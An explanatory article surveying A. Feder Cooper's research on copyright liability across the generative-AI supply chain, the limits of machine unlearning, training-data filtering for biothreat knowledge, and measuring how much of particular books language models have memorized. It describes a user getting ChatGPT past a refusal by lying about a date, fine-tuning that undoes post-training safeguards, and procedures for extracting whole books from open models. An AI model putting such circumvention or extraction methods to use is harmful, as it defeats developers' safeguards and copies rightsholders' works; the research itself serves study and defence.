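# A. Feder Cooper on machine unlearning, memorization and the generative-AI supply chain

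## Copyright along the generative-AI supply chain, 2023

A. Feder Cooper is a computer scientist who studies how to measure what machine-learning models do and works with legal scholars on what those measurements mean for copyright, privacy and safety policy. While earning a doctorate at Cornell University, Cooper co-founded the Center for Generative AI, Law, and Policy Research (the GenLaw Center), which holds workshops for technologists and lawyers. Sometime between mid-2023 and 2025, they became a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research and a postdoctoral affiliate at Stanford. They are now an assistant professor of computer science at Yale, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Feder Cooper*. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Miles Brundage lists Cooper on the staff of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit he co-founded to promote outside audits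 of the leading AI developers.

Cooper's best-known legal work began with a wave of lawsuits. Programmers sued over the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in November 2022, artists sued the image-generator company Stability AI in January 2023, and book authors sued OpenAI that June. All of these suits raise the question of whether generative AI infringes copyright. In *Talkin’ ’Bout AI Generation*, Katherine Lee, Cooper and James Grimmelmann declined to answer the question in that form. Lee was then a doctoral student in computer science at Cornell, where Grimmelmann is a law professor. The three finished a first draft in July 2023, updated the cases and technology in September 2024, and published the final version in the *Journal of the Copyright Society* in 2025.

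### How a model learns, and what it can retain

A generative model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training sets these numbers. To train a language model, a program takes a stretch of text, has the model predict each word from the words before it, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more probable. Lee and colleagues use the sentence "In the summer, I like to go to the beach". The model gets "In" and has to predict "the", then gets "In the" and has to predict "summer", and so on. (In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Once the model has been trained on a lot of text, its parameters reflect patterns common to many examples, such as "beach" being a more likely ending to that sentence than "slopes".

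Image generators such as Stable Diffusion are trained differently. The training program adds noise to a captioned picture until it looks like static, then trains a network to remove the noise a little at a time. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure static and removes noise repeatedly, treating the user's request (the prompt) as if it were the caption of a picture hidden under the noise. Both kinds of model generate output partly at random, so one prompt can give several different results.

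Many outputs resemble no particular training example, but some are near-exact copies. Cooper's work repeatedly uses three terms to describe this copying. Memorization means that someone could reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a piece of training data. Extraction occurs when a user deliberately obtains such a copy from the model. Regurgitation occurs when the model outputs memorized material, whether or not the user intended it. Extraction and regurgitation are events that usually involve a user, whereas memorization is a property of the model's parameters that exists before anyone enters a prompt.

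### The copyright terms

US copyright protects original expression but not ideas. Someone who writes a book on the Hindenburg disaster can stop others from copying its wording but not from repeating its theory of what caused the explosion. The statute defines a *copy* as a material object that holds a work in lasting form and from which people can perceive the work, with the help of a machine if necessary. A Blu-ray disc is therefore a copy of a film, even though people need a player to watch it. A *derivative work* recasts, transforms or adapts an existing one, as a translation or a sequel does. The copyright owner has the exclusive rights to copy the work, to make derivative works, and to distribute, perform or display the work in public.

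To win, a plaintiff must show that the defendant did one of these reserved acts with something *substantially similar* to the plaintiff's work, and that the similarity came from copying. Substantial similarity depends on how an ordinary observer would see the protected expression. Juries usually decide this in contested cases and give no reasons, so one verdict is little help in predicting the next. *Fair use* is a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market.

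Liability can also be direct or indirect. The direct infringer is the party whose own act most closely caused the copying, and that party is liable even without intending to infringe. A court held George Harrison liable for "My Sweet Lord" after finding that he had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine". Others can be indirectly liable if their conduct is closely enough connected to someone else's direct infringement.

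### One photograph, eight stages

Lee and colleagues divide generative AI into eight stages, often run by different parties, which they together call the generative-AI supply chain. The order of the stages is partly a convenience, since outputs can become training data and developers revise earlier choices, but it is good enough for following a single work through the chain. Their article reproduces a suitable example, a portrait photograph that a team led by Nicholas Carlini extracted from Stable Diffusion in 2023. The extracted image is grainier than the original and slightly shifted, but immediately recognizable.

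**Creation of the work.** A photographer takes the portrait, most likely with no thought of machine learning. The copyright covers the photographer's creative choices, such as lighting, framing and focal depth, and any later comparison has to be limited to those. The sitter's face and hair are the most obvious resemblance between the original and the model's version, but they don't count because the photographer didn't create them.

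**Conversion to data.** Somebody encodes the portrait as a JPEG file and puts it online. The file is a copy, made with or without permission. Digitizing generally adds no new expression, so the photographer's rights carry over unchanged.

**Dataset collection and curation.** The training images for Stable Diffusion came from datasets curated by the non-profit LAION. A curator decides which sources to draw on and what to filter out. A dataset that contains complete copies of photographs easily meets the test of substantial similarity. In the authors' view, choosing the sources is deliberate enough to make the curator a direct infringer, unless a defence applies, even if the curator did not know which items were under copyright. LAION's practice complicates this a little because it published links to images, and the party training the model then downloaded the files, so the trainer made at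 least those copies. If a dataset records where each item came from, someone can find and remove a particular work later. Datasets scraped from the web mostly lack such records, and a licence for the dataset as a whole does not guarantee that the curator had permission for each item in it.

In pre-training, the trainer picks a dataset, a network design and a training algorithm, and pays for the computing. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, took three and a half months to train on 384 processors, at an estimated cost of $2–5 million. This stage may produce two kinds of copy. The first is the portrait held in working memory during training. Courts in the 1990s treated loading a work into memory as copying, but a 2008 decision excused a buffer that the system overwrote every 2.4 seconds, so the answer may depend on the details of the software and the speed of the hardware. The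 second is the finished model. The authors suggest that a model able to output a work could count as a copy of it, even though the work isn't visible in the parameters, just as a film isn't visible on the surface of a Blu-ray. Cooper and Grimmelmann later defended this claim at length elsewhere.

**Fine-tuning.** A second round of training, on narrower data, adapts the model to a particular purpose. Another organization often does this, as when the research group LMSYS Org turned Meta's Llama into a chatbot called Vicuna. Fine-tuning may reduce how much of the portrait the model has memorized, but it doesn't explicitly delete anything, and the model can memorize the new data too. A fine-tuner can also undo precautions that the original trainer took against infringing outputs. The authors treat the trainer and fine-tuner separately mainly because the two may know, control and want different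 things.

**Release or deployment.** The developer can post the parameters for anyone to download, or keep them on its own servers and sell access. Stability AI did both with Stable Diffusion. If the model counts as a copy of the portrait, each download gives someone else a copy, which implicates the distribution right. Hosting gives the developer more control. It can filter prompts, add instructions to them and block outputs that look too much like training data, although these filters are imperfect. A company that only builds an app around a downloaded model has chosen none of the training data, and the authors see it as at most an indirect infringer for the copying that went into the dataset and the model.

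**Generation.** A user types a prompt and the system produces the portrait. The output is nearly a literal copy, so similarity is not much in doubt once the sitter's features are excluded from the comparison. It is harder to decide who made the copy, and Lee and colleagues describe three possibilities. If a user asks for "elsa and anna from frozen", the user initiates the copying, and the service resembles a shop that lets customers use its photocopier. With the prompt "a golden robot which is not c3po", which got one Midjourney user a picture of C-3PO, the service is arguably the direct infringer and the user is more like somebody who unknowingly buys a pirated book, though Lee and colleagues concede that naming the character makes this less clear. If a user requests "frozen 3 screenplay" from a service built to write sequels to popular films, both may be direct infringers. The portrait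 could likewise be the user's infringement if they typed in its caption hoping to get it, or the provider's if they had asked for a smiling woman in a blue jacket. Lee and colleagues think it unlikely that a court would call both parties merely indirect infringers, because indirect liability requires a direct infringer. In a shorter version of the article for the GenLaw site, they add that the best description will also depend on how the company markets the system and what its interface lets people do.

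In **alignment**, developers use ratings from users or paid workers to adjust the model towards outputs people prefer. Much of this happens before release. Alignment can make the portrait less likely to appear, but the parameters may still contain what is needed to produce it. Machine unlearning, the attempt to remove chosen data from a trained model, has the same problem. ChatGPT once refused to draw the comic-strip characters Calvin and Hobbes, then drew them after a user lied about the year to make the strip seem out of copyright. A court could count this against the user, who was clearly seeking infringing output, or against the company, which had clearly built a system able to detect some of the requests it should refuse.

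Fair use can come up wherever somebody has made a copy, and Lee and colleagues analyse it separately for datasets, models and outputs. If a court found that training on the portrait was fair, the provider would still need a defence for an output that reproduces it, since that copy may have a quite different purpose and effect on the photographer's market. Conversely, an output that looks like nothing in the dataset infringes none of the works in it, even if the curator had no right to copy any of them. Lee and colleagues also point out that the stages aren't independent, because whether an output is fair use can depend on how the curator assembled the dataset, and a developer's indirect liability can depend on what its users type.

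### Why the authors give no single answer

They don't answer yes or no, partly because "generative AI" covers chatbots, image generators, music tools and much else, built by different companies from different data and offered to the public on different terms. Copyright law also raises questions of authorship, similarity, liability, fair use and licensing, and the answer to one often depends on the answer to another. They say openly that they will not decide who should be liable, but they set out the decisions courts will have to make and the probable consequences of each, which range from no liability at all to shutting generative AI down.

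A further reason is that technical evidence has limits. Anyone who has the dataset can, in principle, easily search it for an exact copy of the portrait, but searching for near-copies is much harder. A stronger filter found some passages repeated more than 60,000 times in language datasets whose makers believed they had removed the duplicates. This difficulty is worse for defendants, because a plaintiff needs to find only one copy, while a defendant who wants to prove that the model never had access to the work must rule out every copy and adaptation. Even after a perfect search, a jury would still have to judge similarity. A mathematical guarantee that a system never infringes would need a formal definition of substantial similarity, and no widely accepted one exists.

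Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak took another approach with a measure called near access-freeness, which tests whether a model's outputs are practically indistinguishable from those of a model that never trained on the work in question. The idea comes from copyright law, where a plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant had access to the work. Lee and colleagues reply that copyright doesn't work that way, because someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by saying they would otherwise have copied the same thing from a derivative of it. To apply the measure, a developer would also have to remove every duplicate and close variant of the work from the comparison model's training data, and nobody can yet find them all reliably.

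The framework gives judges a list of facts to demand, though no rule for deciding a case: who chose the data, who held the parameters, what the user typed, and what the filters were supposed to catch. The list seems most useful for the early stages of the supply chain, where such facts help considerably in identifying who copied what. It is less useful for generation, where, as the authors admit, the choice between blaming the user and blaming the provider depends partly on which analogy a court finds persuasive and on what it thinks copyright is for.

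Michael Carroll, reviewing the article in Jotwell in January 2025, valued it for its division into stages, which shows that different actors can play different roles and so face different liabilities. Carroll thought the article was too definite about fair use, and that the argument that training is a "transformative" use, one with a new purpose that favours the defendant, is much stronger than the article allows. Carroll also wanted it to separate two easily confused markets when weighing economic harm. Some rightsholders sell access to their collections, but Carroll argued that this has no bearing on whether training on works that are already accessible damages a market for licences to *use* them.

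The review also departs from the article on a technical point. Carroll says one of the article's lessons is that when an output looks like a copy of a training work, the reason is not that training retained any sense of the patterns as belonging to an individual work. Lee and colleagues say nearly the opposite, that how closely an output resembles a particular training example depends on the model having encoded in its parameters what that example looks like.

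## What machine unlearning can and cannot do, 2024 to 2025

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, gives people a right to erasure, or "right to be forgotten". With some exceptions, they can make a company delete their personal data. A company can delete a person's records from a database, but a trained model has only parameters, which that person's data shaped together with everyone else's. Researchers often read Article 17 as covering the model as well as the dataset, though that reading is still open to debate. Destroying a whole model because one person objected would be an extreme way to comply. Machine unlearning grew out of the hope for a less drastic method, an algorithm that removes one person's influence from a model and leaves the rest in place.

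By 2024 people were also proposing unlearning as a fix for copyright and safety problems. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tried to lower these expectations in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Cooper led the project with Katherine Lee, and the 37 authors came from universities, civil society and companies, including Google and Microsoft. They posted the paper in December 2024 and revised it in October 2025, and it appeared in the 2025 position-paper track of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Their search of a preprint server in December 2024 found 810 papers on unlearning, 428 of them from 2024.

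Cooper and co-authors object mainly that researchers now use "unlearning" for two goals. *Removal* means eliminating the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters. *Suppression* means making a model or system less likely to output chosen content, whatever its parameters contain.

### The methods, their guarantees and their costs

The surest way to remove data is to delete it from the training set and train a new model from scratch, which researchers call the "gold standard". Data left out of training can't have affected the new model's parameters. But the developer has to throw away the old training run, pay for a new one, and repeat the process for the next deletion request.

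Structural removal, also called exact unlearning, gives the same guarantee with less retraining, provided the developer planned for it. Gray and Smith (2025), in *Technologist Roundtable*, give an example from a July 2025 meeting between data-protection regulators and researchers, Cooper among them. A developer saves a copy of the model before adding new data and can later retrain from that copy. Developers can't do this retroactively for a model like Meta's Llama 3 405B, whose training made no provision for it. Even partial retraining is expensive at that size.

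Other methods adjust the existing parameters and come with a proof that the result resembles a retrained model. Because training is partly random, the proof compares probabilities. Write Θ′ for the model after unlearning and Θᵣ for a model trained without the deleted data. In a common version of the guarantee, which Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out, every set S of possible models must satisfy

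Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θᵣ ∈ S] + δ

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, unlearning can make no result more than about 11% likelier than retraining would. This is weaker than certainty, and it depends on mathematical assumptions that real systems may not meet. Nearly all of these methods were also designs for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, and they don't carry over easily to generative models.

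Suppression takes less computation than removal. A developer can train the finished model further to make unwanted answers less probable, or leave it unchanged and filter its inputs and outputs. These methods can also target latent information, which a model learns from patterns across its data and which no single training example states. If one document says that Carlos is visiting Susan on Thursday and another says that Susan lives in Philadelphia, the model may place Carlos in Philadelphia, even though the data contains no sentence saying so that a developer could delete. Suppression doesn't guarantee that the content will never appear. Developers usually test it by prompting the model and checking whether the content still appears, but someone else may find a prompt they didn't try. Cooper and colleagues think these methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning and look more like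 alignment.

The experts at the July meeting agreed that developers did not yet routinely deploy exact or approximate unlearning, and that most relied on suppression filters. Gray and Smith report that one expert doubted companies would save up deletion requests for the next scheduled training run to avoid the cost of retraining separately, because deleting a lot of data at once could make the model worse. Developers may also come to update an old base model instead of training a new one.

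### Five mismatches

Cooper and colleagues list five places where the methods and the hopes for them come apart.

Suppressing a model's outputs is not a substitute for removing what it learned. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a company that trains its model, without permission, on worked mathematics solutions generated by another company's model. The company could later stop its model from answering those particular problems, but if the model is still better at mathematics in general, the company has kept most of what it took.

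Removing information from the training data does not guarantee that a model will keep it out of its outputs. A developer can delete every document containing a certain phone number, and the model may still produce the number from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. The paper's best-known example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set includes people's own photographs from places such as Disney World, so when prompted for "Mickey Mouse" it produces an image that a court could find substantially similar to Disney's character. The example is slightly awkward because those photographs put Mickey in the training data, which means the removal was arguably incomplete. The phone number is a clearer case, but the paper presents it as a possibility, not an experimental result.

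The awkwardness partly supports their argument, because somebody has to decide what complete removal would include. To remove Spiderman, a developer could delete the official images and miss the Halloween costumes, or delete everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, and lose far more than they intended. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for deleting a specified set of data, with a retrained model as the standard of success. In their view, a correctly unlearned model *should* still produce whatever it could have learned from the remaining data, so they would not count CommonCanvas as a failure of unlearning. Anyone who wants to prevent that output is asking for something else. This usage is stricter than Cooper's, but the two papers agree on the substance.

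Models are also not equivalent to their outputs. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one person's records but keeps those of many similar people. If a user enters that person's address and demographic details, the model can still infer their health condition. A user can similarly reintroduce deleted information through the prompt, which Ilia Shumailov, a co-author, and others have called "ununlearning".

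An output that is harmless by itself can also be put to harmful use. For example, someone who already has most of a recipe for a toxic molecule may need only the details of one ordinary chemical reaction. No change to the model could make it possible to predict what this user will do with the answer.

The last mismatch is that unlearning has side effects. Removing one set of facts can change a model's answers about others that seem unrelated. The experts at the July meeting warned that unlearning bioweapons information might make a model worse at science, or even at writing essays.

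### Copyright, privacy and safety

A developer who wants to suppress outputs that infringe copyright has to recognize them, but no program can compute substantial similarity. A filter for Spiderman also needs some representation of Spiderman, probably from training on pictures of the character. A developer could therefore remove Spiderman from the model and still have a representation of him in the system's filter. The filter would probably also block parodies, some of which are fair use.

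Cooper and colleagues also warn against using unlearning as evidence in court. A company might retrain its model without the plaintiff's work to show that it would have produced a similar output anyway, but copies or adaptations of the work may remain in the data, which is also a problem for near access-freeness. A plaintiff might instead argue that the output changed once the work was removed. This argument is a little more convincing but also flawed, because two models trained on exactly the same data can give different outputs, so removing the work may not have caused the change.

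Removing a person's data can sometimes resolve a privacy complaint. If they object only that a company used their data without consent, retraining the model without it may be enough, even if the model can still guess things about them from other people's data. But the data can be hard to find. A developer asked to delete someone's photographs has to decide whether to delete family pictures and shots where the person is in the background, and the tools for finding faces in huge datasets make mistakes. In other cases the law may accept suppression instead of removal. A 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on Google's duty to remove links from its search results did not necessarily require the company to delete the underlying data.

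Inferred facts are harder to remove. California's regulators treat an inference about a consumer as personal information if a business uses it to build a profile. A company can delete an inference it has stored, but if the model is merely able to make the inference, there is nothing to delete, and the company can only try to suppress the answer.

Hutson, Whitney and Conrad build on Cooper's paper in *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law-review article, and still see a use for unlearning as one partial remedy among several. They would match the remedy to the harm, from targeted unlearning up to destroying the model. They also suggest that companies use filters for everyday safety and reserve the expensive methods, which leave a record for auditors, for legally significant requests.

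Some safety targets are easy to define, and a developer can delete them, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus or intimate images that people never agreed to share. Dangerous knowledge is usually harder to define. A model could work out formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course, and deleting all of that material would be a drastic way to prevent it. Drug discovery raises a similar problem, because these systems are meant to make new molecules easier to design, and only laboratory tests and trials can show which molecules are safe.

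### What the authors recommend

Cooper and colleagues want researchers to work out whether a particular law requires removal or suppression, then test each method against that law. They suspect that suppression is often what people care about. They also want evaluators to look at whole systems. An open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, can't include its developer's filters, so whoever builds on the model has to add their own.

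They advise judges and regulators to ask whether a developer made reasonable efforts. For example, a regulator might expect a company to remove the specified data and suppress related outputs, but not seek a huge fine if something similar still got through. They leave the threshold for others to set, which is a large gap, because a company could call almost any minimal filter reasonable. For privacy, they do expect the threshold to depend on how hard the information is to extract afterwards.

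They also tell policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X". Nobody has built a general-purpose computer that can't be used for fraud, and they think generative AI has the same problem. They predict that technical solutions for unlearning are unlikely to improve much soon.

### Does filtering the training data work better?

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote for the May 2024 AI Seoul Summit, was more optimistic. It listed unlearning as a technique that can help remove undesirable capabilities, such as those useful for making bioweapons. This is a modest claim, and Cooper's group agrees that unlearning may make some unsafe outputs less likely, but disputes that it removes the underlying capabilities. For methods that modify a finished model, the evidence favours Cooper's group, because at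 most a few hundred steps of further training consistently undo them.

That figure comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), who thank Cooper for discussions in *Deep Ignorance*. They instead kept the dangerous material out of the training data from the start. They trained several language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. A keyword list flagged documents containing at least two terms associated with biological threats. The stricter filter dropped every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the main training set. In the weaker version, a classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final phase of training and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

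O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. When the filtered models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not decline. The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on biothreat-related papers. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this fine-tuning, over ten times more than the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text broke those safeguards but had no such effect on the filtered models.

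Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. The largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was only about one 30th. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models grew, with a slight loss in biology. They also compared filtering with RMU, a leading unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal processing of the unwanted topic. An attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore medical ability after token filtering as after RMU.

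These results weaken the second mismatch as practical advice. Cooper's group described developers as choosing between removing too little and removing far too much. O'Brien's team deliberately removed too much, which did hardly any harm on their tests. They suspect this works because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents. Filtering out toxic text has been much less effective at preventing toxic behaviour, which doesn't depend on precise facts. Famous cartoon characters are probably difficult too, because they appear in so many unlabelled snapshots.

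The experiments don't provide the guarantee that Cooper's group said was missing. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it well, much as the third mismatch would predict. None of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises the same worry about models with online search. The high-school chemistry problem is also unsolved. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless, filtered data. The *Deep Ignorance* models were also weak for their size, and the tests measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to build a weapon.

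Filtering can't help someone who asks for deletion after training has finished. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to that case. It begins with an experiment that supports Cooper's third mismatch better than anything in Cooper's own paper. The researchers took a small model trained on English and Korean and trained it to imitate a model that had seen only English, until their outputs were almost identical. Then they fine-tuned both on Korean. The imitator learned it much faster, so its parameters had evidently kept something that its outputs no longer showed. A randomly initialized model trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

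Their method, UNDO, builds on this. It first suppresses the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, and then damages the parameters by mixing in random noise:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

Here N is the noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how far the model moves from its old parameters towards a fresh start. The damaged model is then trained to imitate the suppressed one. A higher α makes the removal harder to reverse, but the model then needs more training to repair. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute and requiring labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

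This is a real improvement, but the main result comes from small models that had to forget Korean, or multiplication and division. Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried UNDO on weapons-related knowledge in Google's Gemma-2-2B. It made relearning harder but lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by an average of 4.88%, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. They attribute this to the short repair phase, which used only a tiny fraction of the data used to train the original model. UNDO also needs 60–80% of the compute of full retraining, which is still far too much for one person's deletion request.

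The forecast has mostly held up for the problem that started the field, deleting data from a finished model with little compute. *Deep Ignorance* and UNDO both came out before the October 2025 revision, and Cooper and colleagues evidently did not think they changed the outlook. A 2026 survey, *Unlearning in LLMs*, still describes current solutions as immature, with most methods trading off practicality, completeness and robustness. But the forecast looks too pessimistic for a policymaker who mainly wants new models to lack certain dangerous knowledge, because filtering training data has made that much more realistic. Meanwhile, checking a finished product may be getting harder. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, conclude that tests of the model alone can't establish that information is gone from a system that also has its own memory, looks things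 up and receives later updates.

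## Measuring how much of a book a model has memorized, 2025 to 2026

Both sides in the copyright suits make sweeping claims about memorization. Plaintiffs describe language models as giant copying machines, while defendants call memorization a rare bug in systems that otherwise store only statistical patterns. Until 2025, research gave little help in deciding between them because it mostly reported the percentage of randomly chosen training passages that a model could reproduce. That average works well enough for comparing models, but a copyright owner has to show that someone copied a particular work, and a model with a low average may still have memorized an entire book. Cooper and various co-authors have since tried to measure memorization one book at a time.

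### Extraction probability

The standard test takes 100 tokens of training text, prompts the model with the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50 (about 37 words). The model picks the most likely token at every step, so each passage gets a single yes or no. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024), which Cooper co-wrote, showed how this test can miss a memorized passage. In its example, the open model Pythia 12B got the first 36 tokens right but ranked the correct next token second, so it picked a wrong token and never returned to the original text. Chatbots, however, usually choose at random among the likely tokens. With that kind of sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage, so a user could expect to see it after about six tries.

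Hayes and colleagues therefore proposed recording the probability itself. A passage's extraction probability is the chance that a model, given the text before it, continues word for word for a set length. It is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each correct token, assuming that it has got all the earlier ones right:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

A researcher with access to the model can calculate this by running the passage through it once and reading off the 50 numbers, without generating any text.

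The product shrinks quickly. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, the product is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, for 50 tokens and about 0.0027% for 100. An extraction probability of even 1% for a 50-token passage therefore means that the model was confident about nearly every token, and if the prose is distinctive, the most plausible reason is that the model memorized it. The extraction probability, p, also determines how many tries extraction would take. The chance of getting the passage at least once in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average number of tries needed is 1/p, or 1,000 if p is 0.1%.

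### Two hundred books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues applied this measure to 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta, among others, used for training. For each book, the team took a window of 100 tokens, with 50 as the prompt and 50 as the target, and calculated the extraction probability. They then moved the window forward ten characters and repeated the calculation until they reached the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* produces about 27,000 windows. The windows overlap heavily because the team usually didn't know how the developer had divided the text for training, and a test that starts in the wrong place could miss memorized text.

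The team counted a target as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. They defined *extraction coverage* as the share of a book's characters that lie in at least one target at or above a chosen threshold. With a higher threshold, coverage includes only text that the model is more likely to generate.

An average across many books can hide how much a model has memorized of one. By the 0.1% standard, Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly sampled Books3 passages but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. More than half of the novel (54.39%) lies in targets with a probability of at least 25%, which the model would generate in about four tries or fewer on average.

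The table compares the first Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
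| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Most of the 200 books had results similar to those for *Sandman Slim*. The heavily memorized ones are often popular, but popularity doesn't fully explain the differences. Llama 3.1 70B covers about 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba cover 3.9% and 5.8%. Within Meta's own series, newer models typically memorized more of particular books than older ones of the same size. Coverage also depends on prompt length. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, it rises from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the prompt grows from 50 tokens to 800.

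High coverage doesn't mean that anyone can extract the whole book in one piece. Someone using this procedure would need at least half the book for prompts, and might have to sort through a thousand answers to find each correct continuation. To test something closer to actual copying, the team gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" from the first line of *Harry Potter* and let it continue, feeding its own output back in as the next prompt. They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once, keeps the most probable, and gives the same result every time. Their only other help was to insert the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped generating at the end of a chapter.

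The model produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, and most of the differences were in formatting. Cooper and colleagues call this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested. Ma, Domingo and colleagues report another case in *Memorization*, where they rebuilt *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens with models from the Llama 3 70B family. They also found that extraction rates rise with a book's popularity, probably because popular books have more duplicates in the training data.

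### Ruling out coincidence

A capable model might produce 50 correct tokens because the prose is predictable. To check, the team ran their procedure on books the model couldn't have memorized. They first tested Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. They found extractable text in only four small places, all widely copied quotations that Phi 4 had very likely seen elsewhere, such as passages from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech.

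The other control tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. In *Great Big Beautiful Life*, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations passed the 0.1% threshold. The most likely passage in the remaining text had about a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated.

Because the gap is so wide, the cutoff almost certainly excludes a lot of text that the models have memorized. Some passages also need longer prompts than the main experiments used, and the test rejects any continuation with a single wrong token. The coverage figures are therefore lower bounds. They also don't measure how much of Books3 as a whole a model has memorized. The team drew 100 of the books at random and picked the other 100 deliberately, including plaintiffs' works, bestsellers the team expected models to have memorized, and some obscure titles. The 200 books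 make up about 0.1% of the collection.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (July 2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tried to find out how low the cutoff could go. They paired four Books3 titles with later books by the same authors, published after Llama 3.1 was trained, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They removed quotations from older works (*Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven"), then took the highest probability the model assigned to text in each new book as the level that an author's predictable prose can reach without memorization. For Llama 3.1 70B, these levels ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹.

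By this standard the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but nobody could extract most of that text by sampling. A user sending a thousand prompts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. Only 12.3% of the novel is in passages that a user would almost certainly get word for word within 100,000 tries. Cooper and colleagues would now reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that exceeds the control level and that a user could get within a realistic number of tries.

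The 68.5% figure is the less certain of the two. It depends on one later novel being a fair comparison, and the cutoff is the highest value observed in that novel, with no known error rate. The figure doesn't depend much on the exact cutoff, however, because 55.6% of the book still passes when the cutoff is 100,000 times higher.

### Counting near-exact copies

If a model writes "money— that" where the book has "money—that", the exact test records a failure. A person comparing the texts would hardly notice the extra space, and the legal test of substantial similarity doesn't require an exact match. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues therefore count any continuation within five edits of the 50-token target as a match, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The extraction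 probability is then the sum of the probabilities of all these continuations.

This sum is very hard to calculate because replacing at most two tokens already gives more than a trillion versions. A researcher could instead generate many continuations and count the close ones, but a reliable estimate near the 0.1% threshold would take about 100,000 samples for each passage.

The team's method again uses beam search. At each step, the program extends each of the 20 most probable continuations with its 40 most likely next tokens, then keeps the best 20. At the last step it keeps all 800 candidates, discards those more than five edits from the target, and adds up the probabilities of the rest. This takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. A continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% has to follow the model's top choices almost all the way, because at most three of its 50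 tokens can have a probability as low as 10%. The search therefore has a good chance of finding it.

The result may be too low but never too high, because the program calculates the exact probability of every version it finds, and any version it misses would add to the total. If it drops every close version during its search, it misses the passage entirely.

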